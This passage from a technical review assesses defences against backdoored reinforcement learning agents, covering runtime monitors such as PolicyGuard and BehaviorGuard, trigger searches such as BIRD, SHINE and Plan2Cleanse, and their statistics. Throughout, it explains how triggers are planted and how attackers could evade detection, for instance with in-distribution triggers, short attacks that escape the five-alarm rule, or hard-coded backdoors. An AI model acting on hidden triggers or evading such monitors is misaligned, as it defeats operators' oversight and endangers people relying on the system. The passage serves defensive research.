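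With a single inducing point, and ignoring the uncertainty about the value there, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance from that point. The variance is 0 at d = 0, 0.22 at d = 0.5, 0.63 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2. It can barely rise after that, so the score shows whether behaviour is unfamiliar, but not how unfamiliar it is once d exceeds about 2.

The model compares whole episodes as well as steps, but a live monitor has to score an episode before it ends. At step 50 of a 200-step episode, for example, Guo and Huang join the 50 real steps to steps 51 to 200 of a recorded clean episode and calculate the variance at step 50. They repeat this with many other recorded episodes and use the interquartile mean of the results as the final score. This mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so that a few odd combinations don't distort the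 score. Detection got worse with fewer than 64 combinations.

The joins can be unnatural. For example, a ball may jump across the screen between steps 50 and 51. This should have only a limited effect on the score, because the summary of the first 50 steps depends only on what really happened, and the borrowed steps affect only the whole-episode part.

### Results in seven games

The table compares PolicyGuard's AUROC with that of SHINE, which needs the complete episode first. The triggers are pixel patches in the first three games and an opponent's movements in the other four.

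| Game | PolicyGuard, learned | SHINE, learned | PolicyGuard, hard-coded | SHINE, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.878 | 0.821 |
| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.841 |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
| Run to Goal (human-like) | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.904 | 0.796 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.901 | 0.816 |
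| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.881 | 0.826 |

PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 with patches and 0.859 with opponent triggers for learned backdoors, and 0.868 and 0.878 for hard-coded ones. Hard-coding did not help the attacker here, which makes sense because an if-statement can disguise how the agent decides to lose, but the agent still has to take the losing actions. These figures are not comparable with BehaviorGuard's, because PolicyGuard scores single steps, and only the first four after the trigger, while BehaviorGuard scores whole runs.

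Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard did slightly better in Breakout than in Pong, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.843. In Breakout, it caught 79.6% of triggered steps with a false positive rate of 9.7%. At a rate of 10%, a harmless episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before intervening, since the backdoored agents usually needed at least seven bad actions to lose an Atari game and ten to lose a contest. But neighbouring steps share almost all of their history, so a false alarm on one makes another on the next more likely, and the published rates do not show how much waiting would help.

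PolicyGuard worked with patches from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and with random observation noise up to a magnitude of 0.2, above which detection dropped sharply. Results were steadier on Pong and Breakout than on the contests, which Guo and Huang think is due to the image networks used for Atari. All the tests were in simulation, and they acknowledge that nobody has checked whether the variance remains a useful signal with real sensors.

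The results are harder to interpret because the harmless steps in the test set came from benign policies and the triggered steps from backdoored ones. Any difference between the two groups of policies, even one unrelated to the trigger, could count as successful detection. The backdoored agent's own ordinary steps would make a fairer comparison, since false alarms would come from those steps in use. None of the tested policies supplied the clean record, which is encouraging because it suggests that a record from one policy can serve for another.

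Second, the trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step, so it would begin at step 5 on average, and within the first ten steps in 89% of episodes, while harmless steps could come from any part of an episode. Given the findings of Mittag and colleagues, this difference in timing is a real concern, though it is hard to say whether it would make detection look easier or harder. Opening moves are similar across games, which should make them look familiar, but the recurrent network also has little history to use at that point. Comparing triggered and untriggered steps from the same agent, at the same point in the episode, would deal with both problems.

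### What the theorem proves

Guo and Huang support the method with a mathematical argument in two parts. The first part is about familiar behaviour and comes from Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*. For a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, their bound is

variance ≤ (n(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + s²) / (n(1 + 2Lρ) + s²)

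Here n is the number of recorded steps within a distance ρ of the new one, L limits how fast the kernel can change with distance, and s² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The next table gives the bound for L = 1 and s² = 0.1.

| Recorded steps nearby (n) | Distance (ρ) | Highest possible variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

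Ten close examples are enough to reduce the variance to about 5% of its maximum. To get it near zero, the defender needs many very close examples. Lederer and colleagues show that this gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If recorded steps filled all 128 dimensions of a summary, halving the distance to the nearest ones would take roughly 2¹²⁸ times as much data. Real behaviour probably occupies a much smaller region, so it would take far less data than that.

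The formula gives an upper bound on the variance, but detection also needs a lower bound. For a step with no recorded neighbours, the upper bound is 1, which is the highest value the variance can have, so it does not guarantee that the variance of such a step will be high.

The second part of the argument is meant to fill this gap. Guo and Huang state that triggered steps have a higher expected score than harmless ones, provided that the triggered steps' summaries are farther from their nearest inducing points by some margin. The theorem therefore assumes that triggered behaviour is unfamiliar to the model, but a defender wants to know whether it is.

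The proof also has a gap even if one grants the condition. It assumes that a step with a lower similarity to every inducing point must have a higher variance. This can fail when the inducing points resemble each other. With two of them, and again ignoring uncertainty about their values, the variance is

1 − (a² + b² − 2abc)/(1 − c²)

where a and b are the step's similarities to the two points and c is their similarity to each other. Let c = 0.9. A step with similarities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.147. A step with similarities of 0.85 and 0.60 is clearly farther from both points, yet its variance is 0.134. It lies almost in line with them, and a smooth function is easier to extrapolate along a line. For steps very far from all the inducing points, the variance does approach 1 and the conclusion holds. The gap matters for behaviour that is only slightly unusual, which is where a careful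 attacker would aim.

A more practical worry is that the encoder may have learned to give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same summaries as familiar ones, in which case distances between summaries mean little. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this problem feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They show that training a neural network together with a Gaussian process encourages it, because the training objective rewards the network for making its outputs similar.

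In their test, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to recognize pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. One model had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, and another had 0.876. Two models with a constraint that roughly preserved distances between inputs had AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.958. The constrained models also used a different network design, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes the same problem in a more recent model, which needed tight limits on the kernel's distance scale, among other measures.

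Guo and Huang describe no such constraint on their encoder. Training it to predict rewards does little to make it preserve details that never affect rewards in clean play, such as the colour of an empty corner of the screen. In their experiments, however, triggered steps had visibly higher scores in every game and lay apart from the inducing points in a two-dimensional map of the summaries. The assumption therefore seems to have held for the triggers they tested.

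### Triggers that belong in the scene

Those triggers were conspicuous. The patches contained random pixels, and the opponents' trigger movements were random joint settings. Either could look unfamiliar before the agent misbehaved, so the trigger itself may account for part of the high score.

An in-distribution trigger does not stand out as an unusual observation. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) gives the example of a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction in Breakout. Ashcraft and Karra also built a version of LavaWorld in which the trigger is a cross of lava. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the cross and walked to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it. They expected such triggers to be harder to detect, because most detection methods look for anomalies, but did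 not test this.

With a lava cross in view, PolicyGuard would have to rely mainly on the action. It has a better chance than BehaviorGuard because a competent agent almost never moves forward when lava is directly ahead, though it often does elsewhere. The encoder would have to preserve that connection between the view and the action, and research on ordinary faults gives some reason to doubt that it would. Mittag and colleagues found that several detectors easily detected corrupted observations but had difficulty detecting changes in how the environment responded to the agent's actions. In their later work, giving a detector the actions as well as the states raised its AUROC by only 0.010. These were faults in sensors, motors and physics, so they are an imperfect guide to backdoors.

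The robot experiments are more encouraging. Although each of GoBA's movements is plausible on its own, all the anomaly detectors in *TMT* detected the attack much better than chance on familiar tasks. However, GoBA's trigger is a physical box placed in the scene, which a detector may notice as a new object.

An in-distribution trigger can also get into the clean record. If a lava cross forms naturally in one episode out of 1,000, about 20 of PolicyGuard's 20,000 clean episodes will contain one. A backdoored agent would walk into the lava in most of them, and the defender would record this as normal behaviour. The bound on familiar behaviour would then help the attacker, since ten close examples were enough to cut the maximum variance to 5% in the earlier calculation. The attack might still stand out, because a few hundred inducing points may not cover something so rare. But they may also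 miss rare harmless manoeuvres, which would then raise false alarms.

Discarding every failed episode from the record would remove most of the contamination in LavaWorld, where walking into lava earns no reward. It would also remove the agent's ordinary mistakes, so the monitor would flag similar failures as signs of a backdoor. It would not help against a backdoor that lets the agent finish its task while also doing something else the attacker wants.

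## Searching for hidden triggers in simulation

A runtime monitor can react only once the attacker shows the trigger. A defender can also search for the trigger first, by trying inputs until one makes the agent fail or estimate an implausibly high future reward. Most of this search can happen before deployment, and if it succeeds, it reveals roughly what the trigger is.

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) looks for a change to the observation that raises the agent's estimate of its future reward. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes in which the agent failed and works back to the cause. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent to make the agent lose, while *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues) searches directly through the moves an opponent could make.

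| Method | What the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Policy and value networks, clean environment | Suspected trigger, verdict on the agent, retrained policy |
| SHINE | Policy network, failed episodes from an environment where the trigger appears | Suspected trigger, retrained policy |
| PolicyCleanse | An agent to play against, its rewards, a simulator (parameters only for repair) | Opponent moves that cause failure, verdict, retrained policy |
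| Plan2Cleanse | Black-box access to the agent, its rewards, a simulator | Opponent moves that cause failure, verdict |

### Looking for an inflated value

Many training methods produce a value network alongside the policy, which estimates the return that will follow an action. TrojDRL's altered rewards teach this network a high estimate for the attacker's action on triggered steps, even though the real game is about to go badly. BIRD looks for a change Δ to the observation that maximizes the average of

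Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

where s is an observation, π gives the agent's action and Q is the value network's estimate.

Many meaningless patterns could also raise this number, so BIRD penalizes large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours small, compact patches. It samples many patterns, scores them with the value network and shifts its search towards those that score well. It avoids the value network's gradients because they could lead to a pattern that inflates the estimate without affecting the agent's actions.

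The defender then runs the agent with and without the pattern and calculates

φ = (average return with Δ − average return without Δ) / R

where R is the largest possible difference in return. BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. If R is 100 and the pattern cuts the average return from 95 to 3, φ is −0.92 and the agent fails the test. In a clean agent, a pattern that raises the value estimate should improve play or make little difference.

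The threshold works only for agents that normally play almost perfectly. With R = 100, an agent that normally averages 80 could not reach −0.9 even if the pattern reduced its return to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, the backdoored agents normally won only 52.8% of games, so BIRD must have used a smaller R or another threshold. The researchers acknowledge that weaker agents need a different threshold.

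BIRD was tested on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. Its F1 score was 1.0 in a cooperative combat game, 0.909 in Q*bert and 0.667 in You Shall Not Pass. With only ten policies per setting, a score of 0.909 means that BIRD caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean one. A score of 0.667 means that it wrongly flagged at least one clean policy, and flagging all ten policies would give the same score.

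False alarms also varied between tests. In Space Invaders, the researchers changed the trigger's shape, its size and the poisoning rate but reused the same five clean policies, so the variation presumably came from randomness in the search. Based on the F1 scores, the search raised no false alarms with the standard trigger, one with a circular trigger and two with a 5-by-5-pixel square.

The patterns that BIRD finds resemble the real trigger closely enough to expose a backdoor, but retraining on them often doesn't remove it. When the researchers retrained Q*bert agents on the recovered pattern, the agents still scored zero with the real trigger on the screen. Resetting 10 to 30 of the neurons that responded most strongly to the pattern before retraining raised that score to 12,694, compared with the original agents' average of 13,488 without the trigger.

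BIRD also depends on the attack having inflated the value estimates for triggered states. InfrectroRL edits a trained policy without using false rewards, which may be why BIRD could not repair agents attacked this way. Daze, the malicious simulator, punishes the agent for not taking the attacker's chosen action instead of rewarding it for complying, so its triggered states may not look unusually valuable either. An attacker who supplies the value network could also swap in a clean one, as the BIRD paper notes.

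### Working back from failures

SHINE uses episodes from the environment in which the agent already operates, so it doesn't need a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues argue that a defender may be unable to build a clean one, for example because most buyers can't build a realistic simulator of road traffic.

1. Collect episodes in which the agent succeeded and episodes in which it failed.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the individual steps, and select the steps that contributed most to each failure.
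3. At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. Treat whatever remains as the trigger.
4. Retrain the agent to earn real rewards when this trigger is present, while limiting how far its behaviour changes when it is absent.

In Pong, for example, a backdoored agent may ignore the ball once a patch appears in the corner. Hiding the ball then doesn't change the agent's action, but hiding the patch does, so the patch remains after step 3.

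Yuan and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the real ones and obtained F1 scores of at least 0.997 in three Atari games and 0.930 to 0.981 in three contests between simulated bodies. The table shows how the agents performed before and after retraining. Pong scores range from −1 to 1, and the last two rows give win rates.

| Game | Trigger appearing, before | Trigger appearing, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
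|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 833 | 685 | 835 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.4% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 33.5% |

SHINE retrains every agent without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. This is reasonable because retraining reduced clean agents' performance very little, but a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor cheated would still have to interpret the recovered pattern. The whole process took about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

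The larger drawback is that the attack has to succeed first. Yuan and colleagues call their method a postmortem defence and show that 20 failed episodes are enough in Pong. Twenty failures are few for a video game but many for a car. The trigger also appeared often in their tests. Even at the lowest rate, a 10% chance at each step, it would appear about 200 times in a 2,000-step game. An attacker who used the trigger only once would leave a single failure to study.

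### Conflicting evidence about SHINE

Chen, Chin and colleagues wanted to compare Plan2Cleanse with SHINE but could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari performance. They used the official code, matched the trigger frequencies, tried other settings and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author. They don't report the scores they obtained.

Two other papers from 2026 report strong results for SHINE. One, by Yu and colleagues, lists SHINE among the best defences in its comparison. But its numbers, such as these scores for Breakout without the trigger, closely follow those in the original SHINE paper. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE are methods for recovering triggers from image classifiers.

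| Treatment | Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.33 | 445.3 | 19.94 |
| Ordinary retraining | 21.82 | 435.1 | 19.94 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.66 | 252.5 | 19.94 |
| FeatureRE | 22.57 | 450.1 | 19.94 |
| STRIP | 23.91 | 476.8 | 19.94 |
| SHINE | 25.35 | 505.5 | 19.94 |

New experiments would not produce the same ratio six times. The ratio is also constant in Space Invaders, at 1.054. Yu and colleagues appear to have rescaled the 2024 results to their own range of scores. If so, this comparison is not independent evidence that SHINE works.

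Their scores for BIRD and Bharti and colleagues' projection filter match the figures in the BIRD paper in the same way, with a ratio of 1.49 in Breakout. This weakens the earlier explanation for the filter's poor results, which relied on the small clean sample Yu and colleagues used when timing it. The scores probably come from a different experiment.

Yu and colleagues also report results for SHINE that have no counterpart in the 2024 paper. SHINE recovered about 72% of the lost performance when the attacker kept rewards within the normal range, and 88% when the trigger was a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen.

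The other favourable evidence comes from Guo and Huang's comparison of SHINE with PolicyGuard. They measured how well SHINE picks out suspicious steps, whereas Chen, Chin and colleagues tried to reproduce the performance of retrained agents. The findings don't contradict each other, because SHINE could do well at the first task and poorly at the second.

Results for Bharti and colleagues' filter vary between laboratories, as SHINE's do. In Breakout with the trigger present, Yuan and colleagues measured a score of 2.5 for the filter, while Chen, Chin and colleagues measured 21.5. The two teams' untreated agents scored almost the same, at 16.4 and 16.3. Differences this large probably come from how each team implemented the filter, and they make any ranking of these defences provisional.

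### Training an opponent to find the weakness

A trigger made of an opponent's moves is harder to find than a patch because it may last many steps and the harm may appear only later. PolicyCleanse searches for such triggers by training an opponent with ordinary reinforcement learning while the suspect agent's policy stays fixed. Each training episode has two phases.

1. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a human-like body or 40 against a four-legged one. It earns the negative of whatever reward the suspect agent receives.
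2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's losses. The opponent receives a large bonus if the suspect has failed and a large penalty otherwise.

For human-like bodies, failure means falling over. Four-legged bodies rarely fall, so the program compares the suspect's total loss with its losses in 500 runs against an idle opponent. The threshold is

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

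where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. With a median loss of 10 and a MAD of 5, a loss above about 40 counts as a failure. The wait in phase 2 gives a collapse time to develop, though a backdoor that fails slowly enough can still escape.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each game and body type. A single search can miss a backdoor because the outcome depends on the starting positions, so they repeated the search with different random seeds and flagged an agent if any search succeeded. This method classified every agent correctly. In one test, three searches were enough to find every backdoor, while a single search found about 80% in three of the games.

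Searches succeeded less often when the backdoor made the agent move randomly or stand still than when it made the agent fall quickly. Across all variants, the lowest success rate per search was 11.6% for four-legged bodies and 36.6% for human-like ones. At 11.6%, a defender would need 38 independent searches for a 99% chance of finding the backdoor. Running 2,500 training iterations took about six hours.

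The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 50 benign agents per game, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Sumo was also an unusually easy test, because the backdoored agents often collapsed when an opponent did anything unfamiliar, and even an untrained opponent could set off the backdoor.

### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers by planning instead of training an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent. The program runs more simulations on branches that have lowered the suspect agent's reward.

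1. Start from a chosen state and follow the tree to a position that needs further exploration.
2. Choose a new opponent move.
3. Simulate that move and the suspect agent's response, then continue the episode to a fixed depth.
4. Pass the result back up the tree.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then replay the sequences with the highest scores.

Step 2 is difficult because a simulated body's moves are continuous. A human-like opponent has 17 joint controls, so even ten settings per control would give 10¹⁷ possible moves at each step. Plan2Cleanse instead divides the space of moves into Voronoi cells. The cell around a tried move contains every possible move closer to it than to any other move tried from that state.

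Suppose a move is a single number between 0 and 1, and the program has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The cells run from 0 to 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1. If 0.5 did the most damage, the next trial will usually come from the middle cell. Trying 0.6 splits that cell, so the search becomes finer around promising moves. With a set probability, the program instead samples from the whole range, which keeps it from settling too early on one region.

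In step 4, each move takes the score of its best continuation:

Q(s, a) = −r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the suspect agent's reward and the maximum covers the opponent moves tried from the next state. This suits a rare trigger. If nine continuations do nothing and one causes damage worth 100, averaging them would give 10, but the maximum preserves the 100. The drawback is that a single lucky result can also produce a high score, which is why the replay matters.

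The criterion for the replay test depends on the environment. A four-legged agent must lose far more reward than it did against 500 random sequences, judged by the same kind of threshold as in PolicyCleanse. A human-like agent must fall. In a simulated mobile network, the agent assigns phones to base stations, and the opponent is a phone that sends crafted signals. There, another phone must lose a previously stable connection.

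### How often the search succeeds

Chen, Chin and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies per environment and ran each method on 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of runs that found at least one valid trigger. The network backdoors differ in how readily they respond to their trigger.

| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
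| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (human-like) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, highly responsive | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, minimally responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The advantage is largest for the backdoors that respond least often, which an ordinary test is also most likely to miss. The two guided methods did about equally well on highly responsive backdoors. PolicyCleanse also improves with more episodes. Its original paper reported about 80% for the human-like body after 3,000 episodes, compared with 60.9% here after 1,000.

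The random search baseline nearly matched PolicyCleanse on the four-legged body, probably because that body can move in fewer ways and random movements often resemble the trigger. A defender who tested such an agent against an erratic opponent might find the backdoor without any specialized search.

Backdoored agents never met the failure criteria when nobody tried to trigger them, so the collapses were not spontaneous. The full search found no triggers in benign agents. A further test with noise added to the rewards produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes.

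The recovered moves also roughly resembled the real triggers. For the human-like body, their average distance from the real trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for moves recorded from a clean model. Plan2Cleanse stores regions around the moves it finds and later uses those regions to decide when to replan the agent's actions.

Chen, Chin and colleagues report that their search took an average of 46 simulation steps to find a trigger for the human-like body, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. But 46 steps is fewer than five sequences of the length they searched, which leaves almost no time for the search to learn. The average probably includes many triggers found after the program had already located a region where triggers were common.

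The Atari version is less convincing as a search because it needs frames in which the trigger already appears. It divides each frame into 49 squares and fills in one at a time from the surrounding picture. If filling in exactly one of the squares changes the agent's action, that square's location gets a vote. With a square trigger, the correct location received 14 of 15 votes, while the benign agent's leading location received 9 of 18. Chen, Chin and colleagues dismiss the benign result because 9 votes is only 0.9% of the 1,000 frames examined, but the real backdoor's 14 votes are only 1.4%.

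### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a backdoor more when the search method is more likely to find one that exists. Suppose one agent in five has a backdoor like the minimally responsive ones in the network test. If Plan2Cleanse finds nothing, the probability that the agent has a backdoor falls from 20% to about 6%. If PolicyCleanse finds nothing, it falls only to 18%.

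Chen, Chin and colleagues recommend repeating the search with different seeds. Three independent searches, each with a 73.5% success rate, would miss only about 2% of backdoors. But searches of the same agent are not fully independent, because a trigger that is hard to find once tends to be hard to find again.

The search also has no guidance if a partly correct trigger has no effect. In a game with 18 actions, there are 104,976 possible sequences of four moves. If only one sequence activates the backdoor and its first three moves do nothing, 1,000 different attempts have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Trained networks often respond to near misses, which guides the search. A hard-coded if-statement may respond only to the exact trigger, and Guo and Huang found that PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing against hard-coded backdoors.

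The simulator also limits what a search can find. Chen, Chin and colleagues expect their short simulations to tolerate moderate errors, but they searched for triggers in the same simulators the agents normally ran in. A search over an opponent's moves would also not find the piece of foam that triggered the backdoor in Daze's robot. In the network simulator, backdoors were harder to detect when phones were close to a base station, because strong signals masked the damage.

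Finally, the defender has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Yuan and colleagues consider an attack unsuccessful if it doesn't greatly reduce the agent's reward, but a delivery robot could photograph a restricted building while completing its route and lose no reward. Plan2Cleanse can search for any event the defender specifies, so it could look for this behaviour if the defender had thought to define it as a failure.

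## What happens after an alarm

A search before deployment can miss a trigger, so a deployed system also needs a way to respond to its monitor's alarms. PolicyGuard only detects, so Guo and Huang suggest combining it with an existing mitigation method or having the system take a safe default action. The response can be more drastic when fewer alarms are false.

### Most alarms are false

In Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and flagged 10.1% of harmless ones. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, then over a million steps the detector would flag 753 of the 1,000 triggered steps and 100,899 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 753 of its 101,652 alarms, or about 0.7%, would be genuine.

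In general, if q is the share of steps that are triggered, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

| Triggered steps | Genuine alarms | False alarms per genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0% | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.74% | 134 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1,341 |

Better recall would barely help, because if one step in 1,000 is triggered, even a detector that caught every triggered step would be right in less than 1% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10.1% to about 0.075%.

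When triggered steps are that rare, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if catching a triggered step prevents more than 134 times as much harm as a needless response causes. Replacing one paddle movement in Pong could easily meet that condition, but stopping a car on a motorway probably would not, because a needless stop can also cause a crash.

A backdoor usually acts over many steps in a row. If false alarms are more scattered, a defender can filter out many of them by responding only when several alarms occur close together.

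### Waiting for five high scores

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, gives each step the drift score described earlier and calls the score high if it exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. It then applies two rules.

1. If the last five scores, including the current one, are all high, consider a correction. Otherwise let the agent's action through.
2. When considering a correction, replace the action with probability 0.5. The replacement is a reference action, the one the agent most often took at the same time step in clean runs.

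A clean step has a 5% chance of a high score. If steps were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. In episodes of 2,000 steps, that would happen in about one episode out of 1,600.

But neighbouring steps are not independent, and an unusual manoeuvre that lasts ten steps can produce ten high scores. If a high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability of five in a row is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%. That is about 65,000 times the first estimate and amounts to about 40 steps per episode.

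The wait also lets the attacker take four actions without correction. A backdoor that needs four steps or fewer escapes the rule completely, and in LavaWorld a single step into the lava is enough. Longer attacks are less likely to succeed. A backdoored Atari agent usually needs at least seven bad actions in a row to lose. If all seven have high scores, the probability that the fifth, sixth and seventh all go uncorrected is 1/8. For the ten actions needed in contests between simulated bodies, the probability is 1/64.

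The reference action has a different weakness, because the program chooses it by time step, regardless of what is in front of the agent. If a LavaWorld agent usually moves forward at step 10, the program will propose moving forward then, even when lava is directly ahead.

### How much performance it recovers

The correction still did very well in their tests. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the two contests, across 1,000 episodes.

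| Game | Unguarded, no trigger | Unguarded, trigger | Guarded, no trigger | Guarded, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 465 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 775 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,673 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 51.0% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 36.6% |

The guarded agents played about as well as unguarded ones when there was no trigger, so needless corrections were either rare or mostly harmless in these games.

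The Breakout result is harder to explain. The guarded agent scored 518 with the trigger on the screen, while the unguarded agent scored 445 without the trigger, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above the normal score to regularization, which usually means discouraging a network from overfitting during training, but BehaviorGuard doesn't train the network. The reference actions may amount to a recording of a good game, since an Atari game plays out identically if the same actions arrive at the same times and nobody adds randomness. But the backdoored agent still supplies at least half of the actions, which should soon send the ball off its recorded path. Playing the reference actions alone, from randomly varied starts, would show how much of the score comes from them.

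To compare defences across games, Yu and colleagues use a mitigation rate:

mitigation rate = (defended score − triggered score) / (normal score − triggered score)

A rate of 0 means the defence recovered none of the lost score, and a rate of 1 means it restored the normal score. For Breakout, the rate is (518 − 33) / (445 − 33), or about 1.18. The next table gives averages across games.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
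|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Rewards kept within the normal range | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Patch moving between corners | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequence of moves in a cooperative team | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

BehaviorGuard's advantage is largest where the attacker avoids extreme rewards. This makes sense because BehaviorGuard does not use rewards, whereas BIRD and SHINE use them to find the trigger. The first row is weaker evidence because several of the BIRD and SHINE scores behind it appear to be rescaled from older papers.

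Recovery also depends on the detector. In You Shall Not Pass, a version with only the original two drift measures raised the win rate under attack from 18.3% to 34.0%. Adding the density change rate raised it to 50.2%. In Space Invaders, the recovered score fell from 783 to 652 as the patch grew from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 pixels. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger patches cause more frequent corrections, which would mean that the corrections themselves lower the score.

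Preparing BehaviorGuard and running 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes. BIRD needed about 80 minutes to prepare a repaired agent, and SHINE needed 6.75 hours. But a repaired agent runs at normal speed, while BehaviorGuard adds about two and a half minutes to every 1,000 episodes, so BIRD would have used less total computing time after about 25,000 episodes.

### Planning a better action

Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, chooses a replacement action based on the current situation and the dangerous opponent moves that its search found before deployment.

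1. Check whether the opponent's latest move is close to one of these. If not, let the agent act normally.
2. Copy the current state into a simulator and try the agent's own action.
3. Try many variations. Each adds a little random noise to the agent's actions for the first few steps, then lets the agent continue without noise.
4. Take the action that led to the highest simulated return.

Because the agent's own action is one of the candidates, a false alarm need not change what the agent does. The main drawback is computing time. With the human-like body in Run to Goal, each correction takes 500 four-step simulations, or 2,000 simulated steps. A robot that chose 50 actions a second would need 100,000 simulated steps a second while under attack. In the mobile network simulator, a correction takes only 50 simulated steps and averages 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a control loop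 that allows between 10 milliseconds and a second.

The results were mixed. With Plan2Cleanse, the human-like body's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after retraining with PolicyCleanse. The four-legged body reached only 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse, compared with 40.3% after retraining. In the mobile network, Plan2Cleanse kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the 12.1 of an unpoisoned controller. In Pong, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.95 out of 1 with a 4-by-4-pixel patch but reached only 0.75 with a 5-by-5 patch.

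An unpoisoned human-like agent won 47.0% of its games, so the planner must have done more than cancel the backdoor. Looking ahead in a simulator would probably help any agent. Giving the unpoisoned agent the same planner would show how much of the gain comes from removing the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor four-legged result to backdoor behaviour that is subtler and more spread out. The planner may also contribute, because every candidate it generates starts from the backdoored agent's own choice and soon returns control to that agent. The search may therefore find a slightly better version of the faulty movement but not a different way of moving. This would explain why looking more than about four steps ahead brought little benefit. It also fits the result for the human-like body, where noise that kept pushing in a similar direction worked better than noise that changed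 at every step.

Plan2Cleanse also responds only to triggers it has already found, and it needs a simulator that can reproduce the current situation while the agent is running. A general monitor such as PolicyGuard could start the planner instead, so that Plan2Cleanse could respond to unknown triggers too. But 10.1% of harmless steps raise an alarm, so the planner would run about 200 simulated steps per real step on average, even when there was no attack.

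### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield checks what an action would do, so it doesn't need to detect a trigger. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines shielding as a mechanism that monitors a controller while it runs and overrides any action that would break a formal specification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes two common forms. The shield can remove unsafe actions when the agent chooses from a short list, or adjust an unsafe action until it is safe when the actions are continuous.

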